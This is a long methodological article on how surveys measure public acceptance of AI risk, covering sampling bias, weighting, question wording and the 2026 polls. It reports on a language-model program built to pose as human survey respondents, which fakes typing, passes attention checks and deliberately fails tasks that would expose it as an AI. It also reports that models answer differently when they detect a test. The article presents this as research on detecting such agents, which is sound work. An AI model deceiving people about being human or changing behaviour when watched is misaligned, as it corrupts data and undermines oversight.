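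To distinguish the harm people expect from the harm they would tolerate, researchers would have to state the risk as a number and vary it. A limited search of preprints from January 2025 onwards found no choice experiment that varies the probability of an AI catastrophe, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest match, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), puts a price on such a risk using an economic model rather than a survey. In the model, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. That figure depends heavily on one assumed preference parameter. At higher values, the planner would either not build the AI or give up almost all consumption to avoid the risk. The model can't show which value fits real people, but a choice experiment with stated probabilities would be one way to find out.

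## Drawing a sample that represents the public

A choice experiment with stated probabilities would show how much risk its respondents accept. Whether that result applies to the wider public depends on how the researchers recruited them. In a *probability sample*, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. For example, a researcher might draw 5,000 names at random from a national register and write to each person. An *opt-in panel* is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for payment. Nobody knows how likely a given adult is to join one, and people who never go online have no chance.

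Panels are popular because they are quick and cheap. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, surveyed 2,523 Americans in one day through the survey company Prolific and paid each of them £0.75, or about £1,900 in total. Researchers often set quotas to make a panel sample resemble the population. For instance, once enough women over 60 have started the survey, the panel company turns away any more who try to join. The German study of legal AI used quotas for age, gender and education, so its respondents are a *representative sample* in those respects only. The sample could still contain too many people who like technology, because everyone in it had signed up for online surveys.

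Researchers can test survey methods by asking about something with a known answer. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared German surveys with official COVID-19 vaccination records. Among adults under 60, half of the 34 surveys missed the official rate by 9.8 percentage points or more, and most of the errors were overestimates. Probability surveys that combined online questionnaires with paper or telephone ones were off by about 4 points on average. Opt-in web surveys varied most, and some did well. Every probability survey conducted only online or only by telephone overestimated the rate, so random selection did not guarantee accuracy. Among people aged 60 and over, the methods differed less, and two of the combined probability surveys were among the least accurate.

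Vaccinated people may have been more willing to take part, or some respondents may have falsely claimed to be vaccinated. Official records revealed that error, but no records show how much AI risk people accept, so a survey on that question could be wrong by ten points without anyone noticing.

### What the margin of error leaves out

Surveys usually report a margin of error. For a percentage *p* from a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin is

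margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin of error is largest when opinion is evenly split (*p* = 0.5). It is then 4.4 percentage points for the 488 people in the German study and 3.2 points for the 933 Australians who answered questions about catastrophic risk. If researchers drew many random samples of 933 people, about 95% of the samples would give a result within 3.2 points of the true figure.

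This calculation covers only the error due to chance in who is selected. The only information about the sample in the formula is its size, *n*, so a survey of 933 people at an AI conference would have the same 3.2-point margin. Its results could still be 40 points away from public opinion, because people at the conference differ from everyone else in ways that affect their answers (*selection bias*).

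Pollsters don't always make clear whom their sample represents. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and through an online panel. The pollster describes all of them as "randomly selected" and reports a margin of error of 2.2 points, which is what the formula gives for a simple random sample of 2,000. But a random selection from a panel represents the panel's members, and whether it also represents Americans depends on who joined the panel.

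Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows exactly how selection affects an average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the opinion across the population, which is 0.5 for an evenly split yes-or-no question. The important term is ρ, the correlation across the whole population between answering the survey and holding the opinion. If supporters of a release are more likely to answer than opponents, ρ is positive and the survey overstates support. The formula holds for any sample, random or not, as long as people answer truthfully.

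Take the 933 Australians, assume a population of 20 million adults who are evenly split, and set ρ at 0.0005:

f = 933 ÷ 20,000,000 ≈ 0.000047

error ≈ 0.0005 × 146 × 0.5 ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points

The survey would show 53.7% support when the true figure is 50%, an error larger than the reported margin. A correlation of 0.0005 between supporting and answering is enough to produce this error. It means that 501 of the 10 million supporters answered but only 432 of the 10 million opponents did, so supporters were 16% more likely to answer. That difference is plausible if people who enjoy new technology also enjoy online surveys.

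Random selection works because it keeps ρ tiny. The typical size of ρ is then one divided by the square root of the population, or about 0.0002 for 20 million people, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. A larger sample can't replace random selection. Suppose the researchers recruited 9,330 people from the same source, and supporters were still 16% more likely to answer. The margin of error would shrink to 1.0 point, but the actual error would stay at 3.7 points. Meng estimates that ρ was about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump in the 2016 American election. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million voters would be no more accurate than answers from a random sample of about 400.

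Probability samples lose some of their advantage when people don't reply, because researchers choose whom to invite at random but the people invited choose whether to answer. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* could calculate ρ for vaccination in India because the true figure was known. The true figure for risk acceptance isn't known, so researchers can at best work out how strong the selection would have to be to overturn a result. If 80% of a sample supports a delay, selection would have to be very strong to hide a majority against it, whereas slight selection would be enough if only 52% supports it.

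### Correcting a lopsided sample

After a survey, researchers can give more weight to groups that the sample underrepresents. In *poststratification*, they divide the population into cells, such as people over 50 without a degree, and estimate opinion in each cell. They then average these estimates, weighting each by the cell's share of the population, usually taken from a census.

The table shows an invented survey of 500 people who said whether they would accept a certain AI risk. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

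| Group | Share of adults | Respondents | Weight | Accept the risk | Model estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 15% | 200 | 0.4 | 60% | 60% |
| Under 50, no degree | 35% | 150 | 1.2 | 48% | 48% |
| 50 or over, degree | 10% | 140 | 0.4 | 45% | 45% |
| 50 or over, no degree | 40% | 10 | 20 | 10% | 27% |

Without weights, 51% of respondents accept the risk. Poststratification changes the result completely:

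(0.15 × 60%) + (0.35 × 48%) + (0.10 × 45%) + (0.40 × 10%) ≈ 34%

But this figure depends heavily on ten older people without degrees, only one of whom accepted the risk. If one more had accepted it, the result would have risen by 4 points. A standard approximation for weighted surveys suggests that these 500 people provide about as much precision as a simple random sample of 59. The margin of error is therefore nearly 13 points, rather than the 4.4 points for a simple random sample of 500.

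*Multilevel regression with poststratification* (MRP) makes the small cells more stable. The researchers first fit a model of how characteristics such as age and education relate to people's answers, and use it to estimate opinion in every cell. Where a cell has many respondents, the estimate stays close to their answers. Where it has few, the estimate moves towards what the model expects from similar people. In the example, younger people without a degree are 12 points less accepting than younger people with one. If education matters equally at all ages, older people without a degree should be 12 points below older graduates, at 33%. Suppose the model gives the ten actual answers a quarter of the weight and this expectation three-quarters:

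(0.25 × 10%) + (0.75 × 33%) ≈ 27%

Averaging the last column of the table, weighted by population share, then gives 41%. Changing one of the ten answers would now move the total by only about 1 point. However, this method requires an extra assumption. If older people without degrees are much more cautious than the model estimates, 41% is too high and the unstable 34% was closer to the truth.

Elsey and Moss used MRP for their poll on AI risk. They kept 2,444 of the 2,523 respondents and modelled their answers by age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, allowing the effect of education to vary with age. They estimated that 51% of American adults supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it. They also advertised the questionnaire only as "A survey about current attitudes", so that it wouldn't draw people with a special interest in AI.

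Weighting and MRP both assume that within each cell, the people who answered think like those who didn't. That assumption is doubtful for opinions about a technology people mostly encounter online. A 70-year-old who takes paid surveys online is probably more comfortable with computers than her neighbours of the same age and education. Elsey and Moss tested part of this by asking respondents how often they used the internet. People who used it less tended to be more worried about AI, but weighting by internet use barely changed the overall results. About 7% of American adults never went online in 2021, so an online survey cannot reach them. If their support for a pause differed from everyone else's by 30 points, the national figure would be wrong by only about 2 points. Elsey and Moss reasonably conclude that offline adults alone are unlikely to overturn their findings. The many people who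 are online but would never join a survey panel are a larger source of uncertainty.

### From 858 people to 488

A sample can also become less representative during the survey. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, 858 people who fitted the quotas began the questionnaire. The researchers then excluded 259 who did not finish, 93 who failed an attention check, 7 who took less than five minutes and 9 who wrote nonsense. The paper reports a final sample of 488, although these exclusions would leave 490. The quotas controlled only who could start the survey, so losing 43% of those people may have made the final sample less representative.

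The 488 who remained leaned slightly towards the benefits of legal consultation, with an average of 3.29 out of 5. If the 370 who dropped out had stayed and averaged 2.6, the lean would have disappeared. That difference would be large but plausible, since someone who distrusts AI may be quicker to abandon a long questionnaire about it, especially one that asks for several written answers. Respondents gave their age, education, political views and opinions of AI before they read the story, so researchers could compare many of the dropouts with the people who stayed.

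The attention check asked whether the story concerned an assault, a traffic offence, a rental dispute or a divorce. People may fail it because they never read the story, but also because they read slowly, have limited German or were looking after a child. Excluding them could skew the results. After adjustment for other characteristics, respondents with a medium level of education rated the balance of benefits and risks for consultation 0.34 points higher than those with a low level. If less educated people failed the check more often, excluding them would have made the public look more accepting than it is.

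Keeping careless answers has a cost too, particularly for unusual opinions. Suppose 2% of people would accept a 10% chance of human extinction, and one respondent in ten answers yes-or-no questions at random. Half of the random answers will be "yes", so the survey will report

(0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 50%) = 6.8%

Most of the apparent supporters of this gamble would be people who hadn't read the question. It makes sense to publish the results with and without the respondents who failed, as Lundgren and Tallberg did for their seven-country experiment. If the two sets of results agree, it matters less who failed and why.

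### Fraud and survey-taking software

Some respondents lie about who they are. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how a researcher named Litman investigated a global industry of people who filled out surveys for money, exchanged tips on social networks, and traded worker identities for Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. Answers that looked automated often came from people in another country who spoke little English.

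Weighting can make this kind of fraud worse. A fraudster who claims to belong to a group that pollsters struggle to reach is more likely to get into a survey, and his answer then receives a large weight. In the invented table, one fraudster among the ten older people without degrees would represent 4% of the population.

Language models have made false answers much harder to recognise. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to complete surveys by itself. It answers as an invented person with a given age, income, education and home state, and keeps a record of its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent. It also imitates human mouse movements and typing errors. It made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts at standard attention checks. Researchers sometimes set tasks that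 are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as writing computer code in an old language. The program was instructed to imitate human limits, and it declined 97.7% of these tasks.

Westwood also calculated that in seven national polls before the 2024 American election, with about 1,600 respondents each, between 10 and 52 false answers from such programs could have changed which candidate was ahead. The Australian answers about a 1% risk of catastrophe were evenly divided, and adding 50 false acceptances would raise acceptance to 52.5%. If a regulator used such a survey to set a limit, companies and campaigners would have a reason to submit false answers. Westwood thinks surveys of randomly drawn addresses are probably immune, because nobody can volunteer for them.

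Westwood's experiment showed that a program could complete a survey, but it did not show that many programs were doing so. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that the debate confuses three things: people who use a chatbot to help write an answer, programs that complete a survey when a person gives them the link, and programs that stay enrolled in a panel and take surveys without human help. A program of the last kind would need a believable account history and would have to evade the panel company's checks month after month. Westwood did not test whether a program could do this. The distinction is useful, although the journal rejected the reply and two of its five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, which sells access to a panel.

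Prolific also funded a study of 13 survey companies. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 answers from 12 of the companies, but around 16% of 400 answers from MTurk. Westwood replied that outsiders couldn't check the result, because Prolific had not released its detection tool.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because the researchers published their materials and tested people they had watched take the survey in person. They tried twelve detection tests on these people and on AI programs, and kept the five that caught many programs while rarely flagging a human. One checked for unnatural typing. Others hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read. The table shows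 how many respondents failed at least one of the five tests.

| Source of respondents | Number | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 100 | 41.0% |

A person who pastes in text from elsewhere can also fail the tests, so these figures don't measure AI use alone. The tests probably miss few ordinary AI programs. Zhang and colleagues gave commercial AI programs an extended version of Westwood's instructions and caught all of those that worked without human help. They failed to catch one program, whose designer knew all the tests in advance, but it took almost three times as long as a person and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1.

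The false answers also skewed the measured opinions about AI. Respondents rated how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI, and those who failed the tests gave an average of 2.47, against 1.04 for everyone else. MTurk's respondents appeared far more approving than the people tested in person, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed the flagged answers. This shows that contamination can push measured attitudes to AI in one direction instead of only adding noise. A question about cheating on surveys is an unusually direct example, though, because human cheats would defend the practice too.

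People who get some help from a chatbot are harder to detect, and Zhang and colleagues accept that their tests may miss them. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question, though not all of them were necessarily using AI. Even occasional use is a serious problem for a study of people's reasons. If ten Germans had asked ChatGPT for the risks of legal AI, they would have appeared to raise the same concerns independently.

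### Replacing respondents with language models

Some researchers deliberately use language models as survey respondents. In *silicon sampling*, they give a model the profile of a real or typical person, ask it to answer as that person would, and repeat this for many profiles. *Simulating Public Opinion* presents the method as a possible response to the cost of surveys and their falling response rates. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so they may have learned how opinions vary between groups.

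Simulated people seem to reproduce some answers poorly. When Westwood reran an earlier political science experiment with his program, only 0.7% of the simulated people neither favoured nor opposed the proposal, compared with 22.8% of the people in the original study. He had designed the program to give believable individual answers, not to match the population, so a method designed to match the population might do better. Even so, a simulation that leaves out undecided people would be badly misleading about AI risk, on which many people may have no settled view. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* reports that language models also lean towards answers that make a person look good, especially when they detect a test, and on a question about gambling with other people's lives that answer is presumably "no".

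Nobody seems to have published a test of simulated respondents on how much AI risk is acceptable. Such a test would need real people's answers for comparison. Success on familiar political questions wouldn't show that a model can predict these answers, because it can draw on decades of polls about taxes or abortion but hardly any about accepting a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for longer lives. Asking a model 100,000 times would also produce a margin of error close to zero, even though no more people had been surveyed.

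Simulated respondents could still help researchers find confusing questions before a survey begins. They have a further weakness as evidence of what the public accepts, because the company that trains a model influences its answers. A developer could therefore use its own model to influence the decision about how much risk it may impose.

### Which public?

Even a perfect sample represents only the population it comes from. Most surveys of AI risk cover the adults of one country, but a model released online can affect people almost everywhere. Respondents in the German study, who all lived in Germany, rated how many people worldwide could suffer the harm in its story. Their average rating was 3.62 on a scale from "a small number" to "a majority of people in society".

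The choice of population can change the result more than any of the sampling errors above. Lundgren and Tallberg's average safety effect of 12.5 points gives their seven countries about equal weight, although India has more than 20 times as many people as South Africa. Weighting countries by population, so that each person counts equally, is also valid, but China and India then make up almost four-fifths of the total and the effect drops to about 5 points.

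Averaging answers across countries may not be the right way to set a limit on risk. Suppose most Germans would accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of a global catastrophe, while most Brazilians would accept one in 10,000. A release with a risk of one in 100,000 would fall within the Brazilian limit but exceed the German one, and Germans could not avoid the risk by banning the model at home. Separate national surveys would show this conflict, which a single global average would hide, but a regulator would still need a rule for whose limit applies.

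Surveys of adults also leave out children, who make up about 30% of the world's population and would live longest with the consequences. Their absence could matter because opinions vary with age. In the American poll by Elsey and Moss, younger adults were more likely to think that AI could cause human extinction, but the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause. Teenagers might therefore see more danger than their grandparents do and still be less likely to support a pause. Researchers could survey teenagers with their parents' permission, but adults would have to answer for small children.

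A survey can't sample people who haven't been born. Researchers could ask some respondents to answer as if they would live in 2150, and compare the most risk they would accept with the answers of people who respond for themselves. The difference would show how much living people change their answers when they imagine living in the future, but not what future people would accept. How much future people's interests should count is a moral question that sampling can't settle.

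## Errors from small probabilities and question wording

Even a perfectly representative sample of the public can give misleading answers. People may have a belief about a tiny risk but no good way to express it as a number, or they may give whichever answer the question makes easiest. Psychologists studying the first problem began with causes of death, because they could check people's estimates against official statistics.

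In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and four colleagues published a study in which students and members of the League of Women Voters judged how often Americans die from each of 41 causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes two of the tasks. In one, people learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated the yearly deaths from the other 40 causes. In the other, they judged how many times more frequent one cause of death was than another.

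People usually knew which causes of death were most and least common, but they overestimated rare causes, such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated common ones. Some of this error would happen without any particular bias, because people who are unsure tend to guess near the middle of the range. People also made more specific errors, such as thinking that accidents killed as many Americans as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide was about as frequent as death from stroke, which was 11 times more common.

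Slovic and his colleagues attribute these errors to *availability*, the habit of judging an event as likely if examples come to mind easily. Murders and tornadoes are dramatic, while diabetes kills people one at a time and gets little attention. In two American newspapers, articles about homicide were about three times as common as articles about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Among causes with the same actual death toll, those with more deaths reported in the newspapers also got higher estimates (partial correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 for the two papers). This doesn't prove that newspapers caused the errors, since editors may cover the dangers that readers already care about.

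Most people's examples of an AI catastrophe come from fiction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about AI, brought up the film *Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). But judging a danger by the examples that come easily to mind can also make people underestimate it. Slovic and colleagues cite a 1962 study in which people on flood plains treated the worst recent flood as the worst possible one. Someone who has only seen chatbots make harmless mistakes might dismiss an AI catastrophe for the same reason.

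A survey can also change which dangers come to mind. In another experiment, students saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with a final category for "all other problems". With the full diagram, they attributed 7.8% of failures to that category. When the researchers removed three branches, the share should have risen to 46.8%, but it only doubled. Experienced mechanics made almost the same mistake. A questionnaire that lists cyberattacks and job losses before asking about "AI risk" may therefore lead respondents to overlook other dangers.

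### What "50%" can mean

People often call an event "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea whether it will happen. If a survey asks for a number, they write 50% without meaning that the event is as likely as heads on a coin toss. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin described this problem in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999). Their research found that answers cluster at 50% when people can write any number, and that they cluster less when people are shown a scale from 0% to 100%.

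A few such answers can dominate an average. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, and the other 200 write 50% because they don't know:

(0.8 × 0.1%) + (0.2 × 50%) ≈ 10.1%

The average is about 100 times what most people believe, though the median is still 0.1%. Researchers can reduce this error with a follow-up question. For example, the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, has asked people who give a 50% chance of living to a certain age whether they mean that the two outcomes are equally likely or that they are unsure.

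Two American polls from 2023 show how much the answer format can matter for AI. In June Rethink Priorities (2023), the research organisation where Elsey and Moss ran their polls, asked 2,407 adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average was 26% and the median 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would choose exactly 0. In April the same team had asked about the next 10 and 50 years and offered verbal categories instead of numbers, and 66% had chosen "not at all likely". The shorter horizons may account for part of the gap, but much of it could come from the format, because someone who thinks the chance is 1% can honestly call extinction "not at all likely".

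The habit of answering 50% out of ignorance can't be the whole explanation either. The median in June was 15%, so half the sample gave at least that much, and the habit could explain this only if many of them answered 50% for that reason. Some people probably use 10% or 20% to mean that extinction is a real possibility. Elsey and Moss warn that the answers may depend heavily on the question and response options, and they recommend showing the whole distribution, not just an average.

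### Giving people room for small numbers

Ben could not give his limit of one in a million on a scale with steps of 1%, because the smallest answer above zero would be 10,000 times higher.

The answer options also suggest what a normal answer is. In 1995 Slovic and the psychologist John Monahan had people judge the chance that psychiatric patients would harm someone. Those whose response scale included several options below 1% gave much lower probabilities than those whose scale had mostly larger numbers. Reference points have a similar effect. In the 1978 research on causes of death, people who were told that electrocution killed about 1,000 people a year generally gave lower estimates for other causes than those who were told that road accidents killed 50,000.

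Researchers have tried several formats that make small answers easier to give. Steven Woloshin and colleagues (2000) drew a scale with a magnifying glass over the part between 0% and 1%, so people could mark a chance such as one in 10,000. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the 2022 forecasting tournament, compared two ways of asking the public about the chance of extinction from AI. According to Ezra Karger, its research director, people who first saw the odds of some rare events and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave a typical answer many thousands of times lower than people who typed a percentage.

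The lower number isn't necessarily better. People shown a list of very rare events may assume that AI extinction is also very rare, while people given a percentage scale may assume that it isn't. The experiment does show that neither answer can be treated as a fixed belief that people held before the survey.

Researchers can compare question formats by including risks with known frequencies, such as death by lightning. If people overestimate those risks by a factor of 1,000 in one format and by a factor of 3 in another, that is a reason to prefer the second format for AI too. Elsey and Moss suggest asking for the probabilities of several extinction threats to see how people rank AI among them. The ranking may be accurate even if everyone's percentages are too high.

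### Larger risks, nearly the same answer

Surveys about acceptable risk can avoid some of these problems by stating the probability, but people may still barely react to the size of a risk or harm, a problem called scope insensitivity. In a well-known experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked different groups how much they would pay to save different numbers of migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds.

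| Birds saved each year | Average payment offered |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $88 |

Multiplying the number of birds by a hundred raised the average payment by only 10%. People may have pictured one bird covered in oil and paid to relieve the feeling it gave them. Critics replied that the questionnaire also described the birds as a share of the whole population, from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%", so respondents could reasonably have thought that all three numbers were small.

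Surveys about small risks of death have the same problem. Cutting someone's yearly risk of dying by 2 in 10,000 should be worth nearly twice as much to her as cutting it by 1 in 10,000, but in most surveys people offer to pay much less than double. Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham (2001) tested whether pictures would help by asking people about a hypothetical car safety device. People's offers barely depended on the size of the risk reduction when they had no visual aid, but were nearly proportional to it when they saw the risk as a field of thousands of dots. Some of the insensitivity therefore seems to come from poor presentation, which researchers can improve.

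Scope insensitivity is a serious problem for anyone who wants to set a risk threshold. Suppose half of a sample hears that an AI system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, and 50% accept it. The other half hears 1 in 10,000, and 54% accept. Acceptance then rises by only 2 points for each tenfold cut in risk. If the researchers look for the risk that a given share of people would accept, an error of *e* points in the survey multiplies or divides their answer by

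10^(e ÷ b)

where *b* is the rise in acceptance for each tenfold cut. With *b* at 2, a 3-point error changes the limit by a factor of about 32. With *b* at 20, the same error changes it by a factor of only 1.4. So the survey could be accurate about how many people say yes and still be nearly useless for choosing a limit.

A flat response isn't always a mistake, though. Ben would refuse both risks because both are above his limit. To tell him apart from someone who ignored the numbers, researchers would need to include a risk below that limit, such as one in ten million.

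### The polls of September 2026

Wording can change answers even when a question contains no numbers. In September 2026, several organisations polled Americans about the pace of AI development, all within about two weeks of each other. The polls followed a series of AI security incidents and public warnings from people in the industry.

The news outlet Politico and the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 48% said AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. Another 22% didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). CBS and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)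 reports that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, offered respondents four options; 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. From 24 to 28 September, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 members of a probability-based panel whether AI is developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

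| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Is slowing down good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest not sure or no answer |
| Quinnipiac | Four options, including stop and slow down | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

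Estimates of how many Americans support halting AI development differ widely across these polls, and the answer options explain much of the variation. The Politico question, as reported, had no option for slowing down, so people who wanted that had to choose between a pause, continuing and "don't know". Quinnipiac offered that option, and it was more popular than stopping. Support also depends on the kind of stop. Stopping "until their safety can be evaluated" includes a condition for starting again, whereas the CBS poll found very little support for a complete stop.

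The Politico question also combined a proposal with a reason. A person may want a pause because she thinks AI still makes too many mistakes to be good enough, but she could support the pause only by agreeing that AI is "good enough."

Pauses get more support when the question describes a worthwhile purpose. In September the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and would ban "superintelligent" systems. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds supported it. A year earlier, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven in the Bryson Gillette survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The polls also differ in their samples and dates, so the gap between 48% and two-thirds does not isolate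 the effect of the wording.

### Choices that almost answer themselves

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% thought it more important for the United States to stay ahead of the world. Earlier polls with two options gave similar results. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Axios Harris poll covered by The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred speed despite mistakes.

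The agreement between these results is impressive, but all three questions make caution sound like common sense. Few people will choose an answer that implies being irresponsible or getting something wrong. A question slanted the other way, such as a choice between "curing diseases sooner" and "more paperwork for researchers", might produce a majority against caution.

Questions that make people choose one goal also don't show how many value both. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation. At least 3 in 10 must therefore have rated both goals that highly (80% + 50% − 100%). Most of them might pick safety over staying ahead if they had to choose, but that wouldn't show how much innovation they would give up for it.

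Another common kind of question mentions a drawback only as a possibility. Quinnipiac found that 86% support making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", which is 31 points higher than the share in the Reuters/Ipsos poll who called slowing down a good thing. Both results can be accurate, since a person may accept a delay caused by inspections without wanting delay for its own sake. A regulator can conclude from the Quinnipiac result that inspections are popular, but not that people would still want them if they took ten years.

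### How many Americans fear extinction?

Headline figures on extinction from AI also varied widely in 2026. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Common Dreams quotes Politico's statement that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports that 33% saw a high risk of extinction in an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters called extinction likely in a poll for the magazine *The Argument* between 29 May and 3 June.

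Most of the gap disappears once the answers are cut at a similar point on the scale.

| Poll | Including moderate answers | Strong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 38% very concerned |
| Politico/Public First | 63% at least a "moderate" risk | 37% "significant" or "almost certain" |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | | 33% "high risk" |
| *The Argument* | | 27% likely |

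The shares of people giving strong answers in the three autumn polls are within 5 points of each other, even though one question was about concern and two were about risk. *The Argument*'s figure is somewhat lower, perhaps because "likely" is a stricter word than "high risk", or because its poll came before the summer's security incidents. So the headlines differ mostly because some writers counted the middle categories and others didn't.

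Like scores on a rating scale, these answers can't be turned into probabilities. Politico's summary also changes the question slightly. Someone who sees a small risk would agree that AI "could" destroy humanity but is not counted in the 63%.

Answers to questions about AI's overall effect vary even more. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI is bad for society and 42% said it is good. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% saw a negative impact and 11% a positive one, with the rest unsure or not answering. The two organisations asked within about a month of each other, so opinion probably didn't change that much. More likely, many people have mixed feelings, and the ABC question made nearly all of them choose a side.

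### What wording does not explain

Wording can't easily explain the direction of the results. In every September poll, more Americans wanted slower development than opposed it, whether the question was about a pause, a slowdown or the current pace. The share who apparently wanted no slowdown was also fairly steady, at 31% in the Politico poll and 35% in the AP-NORC poll, counting everyone who answered "about right" or "too slow" in the latter.

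Wording is also unlikely to explain differences between groups who answered the same question. In the Politico poll, 58% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters supported a pause, compared with 44% of Donald Trump's. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The partisan gap is probably real because it appears in two differently worded questions, although words such as "pause" could appeal more to one party than the other.

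Public First put the same question to people in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. That 6-point range is smaller than the 18-point gap within the United States between support for a pause in Politico's poll (48%) and support for a stop in Quinnipiac's (30%). But all six countries are rich Western democracies, and the range would probably be wider if the poll had included China or India.

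### Opinions formed while answering

In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local residents whether the government should repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which the researchers had made up. About a third gave an opinion. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, fewer than one in ten gave one. *The Washington Post* repeated the question nationally in 1995, and 43% gave an opinion.

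The political scientist Philip Converse called answers of this kind *non-attitudes*. He had studied interviews in which the same Americans were asked the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, so many people changed sides that Converse thought a small group had real opinions and everyone else answered as if tossing a coin. Christopher Achen later argued that much of the instability came from vague questions rather than a lack of opinions. Someone with a firm but moderate view may say "agree" one year and "disagree" the next because neither option fits.

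Most answers to poll questions about the pace of AI probably reflect real opinions rather than non-attitudes. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In the AP-NORC poll, which offered three answers, only 8% said that AI is developing too slowly. People answering at random would choose that answer a third of the time, so at most roughly 24% of the sample can have answered at random. But many people without an opinion may instead repeat the mood of the news, and this calculation does not count them.

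Offering a "not sure" option makes less difference to answers about the pace of AI than it did to answers about the invented law. Blue Rose Research (2026) included that option when it asked 6,594 people in March about the pace of AI. 57% said it was too fast, 26% said it was right, 2% said it was too slow and 15% were not sure. Among those with an opinion, 67% said AI was moving too fast, close to the 64% in the AP-NORC poll six months later.

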